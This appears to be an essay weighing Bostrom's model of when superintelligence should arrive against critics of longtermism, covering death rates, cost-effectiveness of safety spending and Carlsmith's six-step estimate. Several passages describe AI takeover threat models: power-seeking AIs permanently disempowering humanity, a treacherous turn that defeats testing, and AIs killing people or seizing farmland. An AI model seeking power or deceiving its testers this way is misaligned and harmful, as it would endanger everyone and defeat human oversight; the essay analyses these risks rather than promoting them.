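Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look more harmful than today's death rate does. The model's constant annual death rate of 1/40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people, or 200 million, die in the first year. That is more than three times as many as actually die. At the model's rate, a cut in risk of one percentage point would justify a delay of only about five months.

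The difference matters most when safety research is slow. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of eight months. With the present death rate, about 0.8 per cent, the wait becomes 11 years. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be far more than eight months. When research halves the risk every year, the change is smaller, from 2.6 years to 4.3. Bostrom's general finding still holds, because all these delays are far shorter than 10 million years, but his model understates the case for a pause of several years.

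### Whose lives, and which of their interests

The best date for superintelligence to arrive differs even among people now alive. An 85-year-old with a failing heart may not survive a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old can probably wait. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that superintelligence should arrive sooner if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

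Bostrom considers one view that instead favors waiting longer, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old would gain little from a successful one. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

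A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would weaken the case for haste, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom models this by assuming that the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. If the system is available now and carries an 80 per cent risk, the best pause grows from about 6 years to 18. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had treated this as a side case and never estimated how likely such a cure was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that it had been slow so far.

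Other readers objected that the models include only two outcomes, a long life or death. A superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery, or obey a small group who used it to dominate everyone else. Someone replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better, but cruelty doesn't need an economic reason, and medicine that could keep a person healthy for 1,400 years could also keep a victim alive as long. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom's models imply, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

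Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raised the separate objection that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom had discussed concern for relatives, but thought it might roughly cancel out, since grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept some haste for their grandparents' sake. That argument leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue after they are gone.

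Such a wish can be very important without counting anybody who doesn't yet exist. Suppose the average person would regard the end of humanity as being as bad as losing K years of their own life, in addition to their own death. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching is then worthwhile only if

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + K)

If K is 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 49 per cent. If K is about 12,200 years, it falls to 10 per cent. Nobody knows what K is. In the discussion, one reader pointed to the centuries over which governments plan to store nuclear waste. Another replied that birth rates are falling and that people save too little even for their own old age. Bostrom thought states came closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and noted that governments often leave later generations with large debts.

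Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, goes further and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to gamble with their lives because, according to a model, they would benefit. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population first, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent.

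This objection doesn't depend on the value of cosmic resources. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the operation would improve his chances, and developing superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. But a long pause would also impose a risk of death on people who hadn't agreed to it, especially the old and the sick. A vote could decide between these risks, but the losing side would still face the risk it had voted against.

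Bostrom told his critics that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He compares it to one party in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each have some influence over a decision, and thinks it useful to work out what each party would want. "Astronomical Waste" and some of his other papers did the same for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments behave, and he asked whether readers would condemn those papers too. One critic replied that the earlier papers had argued for their moral assumptions, while the new one often drops the "if" and states that surgery is the right comparison. Bostrom answered that his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", gave readers fair warning. The critic found this inadequate because existing people also care about the future.

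Häggström has a point about the wording. Whether surgery is the right comparison depends on the moral view, since a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent anyone else from being born. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first. Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but he put it off to keep the text from getting longer and admits he might never get to it.

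Bostrom acknowledges that his conclusions leave out aliens, simulations, trade between superintelligences and the moral status of digital minds, all of which he considers relevant. He also declines to recommend a policy, because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, it might drive research into secret military projects, or let computers improve so much that AI progress became explosive when the pause ended. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

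### Spending on safety without the stars

People can fund safety research without delaying superintelligence, so those who disagree about how soon to launch it needn't disagree about funding the research. A safer launch on the same date is better whether one counts only existing people or all 10^58 future lives. People may still disagree about whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

One effective altruist calculated that, counting only people now alive, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, if it cost less than $234 billion, or about $3,000 a life. He guessed that the first point might cost $10 billion, which would make it more than 20 times as cost-effective as those charities. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would remove most of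 that advantage.

Nobody knows what it costs to reduce existential risk by a percentage point. Another estimate put the cost of preventing existential catastrophe at between $125 and $1,250 for each present life saved. This was based on the assumption that spending between $100 million and $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the equivalent of saving 800,000 lives. A critic pointed out that those sums came from a proposal about how much donors should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that the reduction can be achieved for that much.

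An estimate for biological threats is much less encouraging. If the risk this century is 3 per cent and $250 billion would reduce it by one-hundredth, the money would save 2.4 million lives at about $104,000 each. That cost is too low on a person-affecting view, because many of the people saved later in the century haven't been born yet. If people now alive have an average of 40 years left and the catastrophe could happen at any time in the next 100, about 40 per cent of them would still be alive when it happened. The cost would then be about $260,000 for each person alive today who is saved.

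A price like that is far too high for a charity that can save a life for $3,000, but governments routinely pay much more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies large public spending against catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. By one such calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth up to $16.5 trillion to the US government, the value of 3.3 million American lives at $5 million each. Even the $250 billion programme against biological threats would pass a cost-benefit test. If it took effect soon, it would cost about $2.5 million per American life saved, before counting lives saved abroad.

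A private donor who could save a child from malaria for $3,000 would still need evidence that safety research saves lives more cheaply. The prospect of a 1,400-year life doesn't change the comparison much, because the child might also live to benefit from superintelligence.

### When higher risk makes safety less valuable

Counting future lives as well seems to put safety research far ahead of any other cause, but it may not if the future is dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should often place less value on preventing it. Suppose every century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of all the centuries after this one is

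V = v(1 − r) / r

which is 4v if r is 20 per cent and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent. High risk makes the future short, so people who survive this century gain much less than Bostrom's number suggests.

Suppose a project reduces this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. It raises the chance of survival by f · r, and survival is worth v/r, so the project is worth f · v whatever the risk. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 10 is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. If the project instead removes one percentage point, it is worth 0.01 · v/r, which is 0.05v when r is 20 per cent and 0.5v when r is 2 per cent. At 20 per cent risk, someone who counts every future life would therefore value removing one percentage point at about five years of human existence, rather than at 10^56 lives.

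Thorstad tries to recover the larger value by assuming that later centuries are better than this one. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the value of this century when the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 times when it is 20 per cent. Reducing the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

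Most people who worry about extinction would reply that the risk won't stay the same. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid it, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and then falls to one in 100,000 per century, surviving this century is worth 100,000v, and cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 1,000v instead of 0.05v. Thorstad accepts that this would make preventing extinction enormously valuable again, but he doesn't think there is good evidence that the risk will fall so far.

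Superintelligence might lower the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks an aligned one could help prevent wars, counter new biological weapons and reduce many other threats, and a single disaster would be unlikely to wipe out people spread across many stars. But his case for accepting a delay of over 10 million years depends on a future of about a billion years. To survive that long on average, humanity would need the risk to fall to one in 10 million per century or less. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last only about 500 years, and would almost certainly die out during a 10-million-year delay, before it could settle the stars.

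## What critics of longtermism infer from the cosmic figures

Longtermism is the view that influencing the very distant future is among the most important things people can do today. Stronger versions hold that it is the most important, and these are the versions that can justify a 10-million-year delay for one percentage point of safety. The philosopher Émile P. Torres once published a book defending the general idea but has since turned against it, and in *Against longtermism* calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

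Torres worries about how people might act on Bostrom's figures. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10^23 people who, by Bostrom's estimate, could live in the Virgo Supercluster. That percentage amounts to 10 billion people. If each person would benefit equally, a longtermist who considers only the number of people helped should leave the billion in poverty.

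Bostrom's own comparisons are more extreme. In one that Torres quotes, Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 conscious beings will exist, and concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The inputs as Torres gives them actually yield 10^32 lives, a trillion times that figure. Bostrom also called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". If each killed 40 million civilians, it would take 2.5 × 10^50 Second World Wars to lose 10^58 lives.

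Torres fears that leaders who believed this could use it to excuse almost any atrocity. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists want limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future. Bostrom, however, has argued for keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance among the options. This concern about atrocities is a good reason not to let sums of future lives override everything else, but it has no bearing on whether an AI would take the farmland and sunlight that people need. Häggström, whom Torres cites for the same concern, is also alarmed by AI.

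### Which extinction?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat longtermism as one of seven overlapping movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The other six are transhumanism (improving human beings with technology), extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (spreading minds through space), rationalism (a community centred on Yudkowsky and devoted to better reasoning) and effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible). Torres calls anyone who accepts more than one of the seven a TESCREAList.

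In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) argues that people who warn of human extinction from AI mean something unusual by "extinction". Torres distinguishes three kinds. In terminal extinction, our species dies out forever. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

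| Case | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and nothing replaces us | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paperclip maximiser kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enhanced descendants flourish while *Homo sapiens* dies out | Yes | No | No |

Torres claims that TESCREALists ultimately care only about final and normative extinction, so they would welcome the last case. Toby Ord has written that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander our legacy. Philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we may have a strong moral reason to replace our species with something better. Google co-founder Larry Page thinks digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution.

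These quotations are good evidence that some influential people would not mind if another kind of being gradually replaced ours, but much weaker evidence that they would not mind if an AI killed eight billion people. The definitions differ on peaceful replacement, whereas in the case Bostrom warns about, people die violently or lose what they need to live. Torres and the longtermists would both call that a catastrophe, though Torres thinks the longtermists would mainly regret that the stars' resources were wasted.

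### Who would live in space

Torres also objects to the future longtermists hope for. In the ZNetwork interview *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres says longtermism treats people as containers of value, so more people always means more value. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres asks who the longtermist utopia is for. Longtermist writing contains almost nothing about what Muslims, feminists, disabled people or anyone outside the West might want from the future, and Torres expects that most of humanity would lose if longtermists succeeded.

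Torres had earlier argued that colonising space could go very badly. In reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that planners should consider the risk of vast suffering, but it rejects Torres's "Hobbesian picture" and warns that too much scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the same hopes in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about tech billionaires who want trillions of people to live in space with superintelligent AIs to serve them. He finds this future implausible and morally fraught, according to Science News' review, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. He thinks fixing the Earth will always be the better option because Mars is extremely cold, has weak gravity and lacks oxygen and water, according to Publishers Weekly's *More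 Everything Forever*. "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti," he writes, which the reviewer in The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* considers an understatement. The critic in Book Marks' *More Everything Forever* thinks Becker is at his sharpest on longtermism, the philosophy behind much of the enthusiasm for AI and space.

The obstacles on Mars count mainly against Bostrom's estimate of 10^35 biological lives. Machines don't need air, and nearly all of the 10^58 lives are digital. Torres similarly argues that only digital beings could realistically build a civilisation across galaxies. Even if machines couldn't leave the Solar System either, an AI could still have a use for the Earth's resources.

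### Where the fear came from

The critics claim that fear of AI grew out of hopes for a cosmic future, and that these hopes still influence which risks get priority and who pays for the work. Their readers may also conclude that the argument for catastrophe is unsound without these hopes. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres examine the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they trace much of the motivation for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. A digest by Globaia notes that their claim is about the ideologies behind the race, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

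There is strong evidence that fear of AI has some of the same origins. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, the same year as his essay about the paperclip maximiser and 11 years before *Superintelligence*. In the *International Journal of Communication*, Kessler describes how longtermism combined Bostrom's philosophy with effective altruism and the ideas of Silicon Valley over the first two decades of this century.

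But Torres goes too far in saying that people like Bostrom originally developed the worry. Bostrom and his colleagues did more than anyone to develop and popularise the argument, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

Gebru and Torres also have their own reason for caution about AGI. They argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use against a standard for that use, but nobody can properly test a system whose purpose is undefined, so nobody can show that it is safe. Bostrom's warning of a treacherous turn leads to a similar conclusion about testing. Neither argument depends on resources beyond the solar system.

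### Money and priorities

Torres reports, without giving a breakdown, that at least 90 per cent of the funding of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known public statement on extinction in 2023, came from the TESCREAL community. Torres also points to large donations from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. *Remarks about longtermism*, a response to Torres on the EA Forum, objects that donations of a few million dollars from a couple of billionaires are weak evidence that longtermism has changed the world. That seems fair about the world as a whole, but a few million dollars can still determine what a small research field works on.

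Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two longtermist philosophers, have estimated that $100 spent on making superintelligence safe could do as much good as saving a trillion lives, if 10^24 more people could come to exist. Torres cites this to show how the cosmic figures make spending on AI safety look better than spending on mosquito nets. The estimate implies that each $100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, $100 would save 0.008 lives, or one life for $12,500. Mosquito nets would then save more lives per dollar, though many governments would still consider the research very good value.

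Ord's ranking of risks depends on the far future in a less obvious way. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines. If the AI catastrophe killed everyone, a 1 in 10 chance would mean 800 million expected deaths, enough to put AI near the top of the list even for someone who ignores the far future. The cosmic figures do more to lower climate change's rank than to raise AI's, because the 1 in 1,000 estimate excludes every disaster from which humanity could recover. Torres is right that people in Bangladesh or the Maldives could lose everything without changing that estimate.

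Yudkowsky gave the most striking evidence about motives when someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors, with enough food, to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". If AGI had a 50 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, someone who counted only the living should accept at most four billion deaths to prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is much higher, which would raise that limit, but he justified his answer by the chance of reaching the stars.

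### Whether the argument can do without the stars

Torres's own writing counts against the charge that the argument for catastrophe fails without a cosmic future. In the Truthdig essay, Torres distinguishes existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential to fill the universe from existential risk as the death of everybody on Earth. Torres thinks nobody should care whether 10^58 digital people ever exist, but says that of course we should care about everybody dying. Torres therefore agrees that the deaths would be terrible regardless of the value of a cosmic future, and denies only that anyone has explained how an AI could cause them.

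Bostrom described hidden nanofactories releasing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots from every square metre of the globe, and Yudkowsky has suggested tiny artificial organisms that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Torres finds these stories unconvincing. Some might reply that a superintelligence could do things that look like magic to us, but Torres answers that anything might then happen, including nothing. This is a reasonable complaint about exotic weapons, though people could also die without them if AIs controlled most industry and took the farmland. That scenario still requires an explanation of how AIs would gain so much control, and Torres can reasonably ask for evidence.

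Torres also objects to multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a mugger demands $5 and threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but the expected harm seems to outweigh the $5. The trick works because he can always threaten more people, so it fails if the stakes can't exceed the eight billion people now alive. Leaving the 10^58 future lives out of the case for worrying about AI therefore makes that case less vulnerable to this objection.

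The origin and funding of an argument don't determine whether it is sound. If a geologist studied a volcano only because he wanted his descendants to reach the stars, and his donors shared that wish, their motives would not affect whether it erupted. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies to Gebru and Torres that people can accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Torres regrets that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now share the doomers' fears, but neither needed a view about humanity's future in the galaxy to reach that position.

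Motives matter more when readers can't check a claim and have to trust somebody's judgement, and estimates of the chance of catastrophe are mostly judgement. A community that attracts people who already find the argument gripping may well produce estimates that are too high, which is a reason to ask outsiders for theirs. One could also suspect that Bostrom imagines AIs as maximisers because he thinks of goodness as something to maximise, but even if that were true, it wouldn't show whether engineers are likely to build maximisers.

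### What later warnings count as the harm

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, set out the danger in six steps in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His probabilities are for 2070, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable price, AIs that make plans, act on them and understand how power would help | 65% |
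| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10. The harm in the fifth step is that people lose control of their own future, whether or not they die. Only the sixth step is about value. It counts as existential any event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation, which can include the loss of cosmic resources. Removing that step raises the product only from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent. A reader with no opinion about unborn people can use 5.4 per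 cent as the chance of permanent disempowerment.

The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement doesn't mention future lives or explain why extinction would be bad. The comparison would be odd for someone who cared only about humanity's future in space, since most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave enough survivors to settle space later. Torres may be right that some signatories had final or normative extinction in mind, but readers can agree with the sentence in its ordinary meaning.

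In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, every person on Earth will die. They also expect the AI to use cosmic resources, as the online supplement's account of star lifting shows, but the deaths alone are enough to justify their warning. Soares's greater concern for the cosmic endowment supports what Torres says about motives, but people can object to being killed without sharing Soares's priorities.

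### Why not a smaller disaster?

Critics can still reply that the decision to warn about extinction at all may reflect a concern for the far future. If only living people count, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of them is 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everybody, and it would be strange to devote a whole field of research to the last 1 per cent. The gap becomes enormous only if the survivors' descendants count too. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

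Some critics think this emphasis also distorts our view of the past. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, accuses Bostrom of a colonialist attitude that downplays genocide and Indigenous suffering. Bostrom dates man-made existential risk from 1945, when nuclear weapons first made it possible to kill everyone. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte objects that treating the present danger as unprecedented distances us from the violence Indigenous peoples have suffered and belittles what they know about surviving it.

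The rejoinder is strong against anyone who ranks dangers only by the chance of extinction. By Greenblatt's estimates, about half of the expected deaths from an AI takeover occur in cases where some people survive, and ignoring those deaths is hard to justify without appealing to future generations. The rejoinder is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who talk about extinction because they expect no survivors. The rejoinder also gives people more to fear from AI, since a takeover that killed half of humanity would matter too.

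Some harms are already happening. OpenAI hired a company that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through examples of violence and sexual abuse, and Torres reports that some were left traumatised. An essay in Noema warns that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It suggests that work on these problems could also reduce the longer-term danger.

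Someone who cares only about living people has to compare such harms by their likelihood and size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, while a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity means 16 million. If money were equally effective against either, that person should spend it on preventing the smaller disaster, even though that disaster would leave more than six billion survivors who could still settle the stars.
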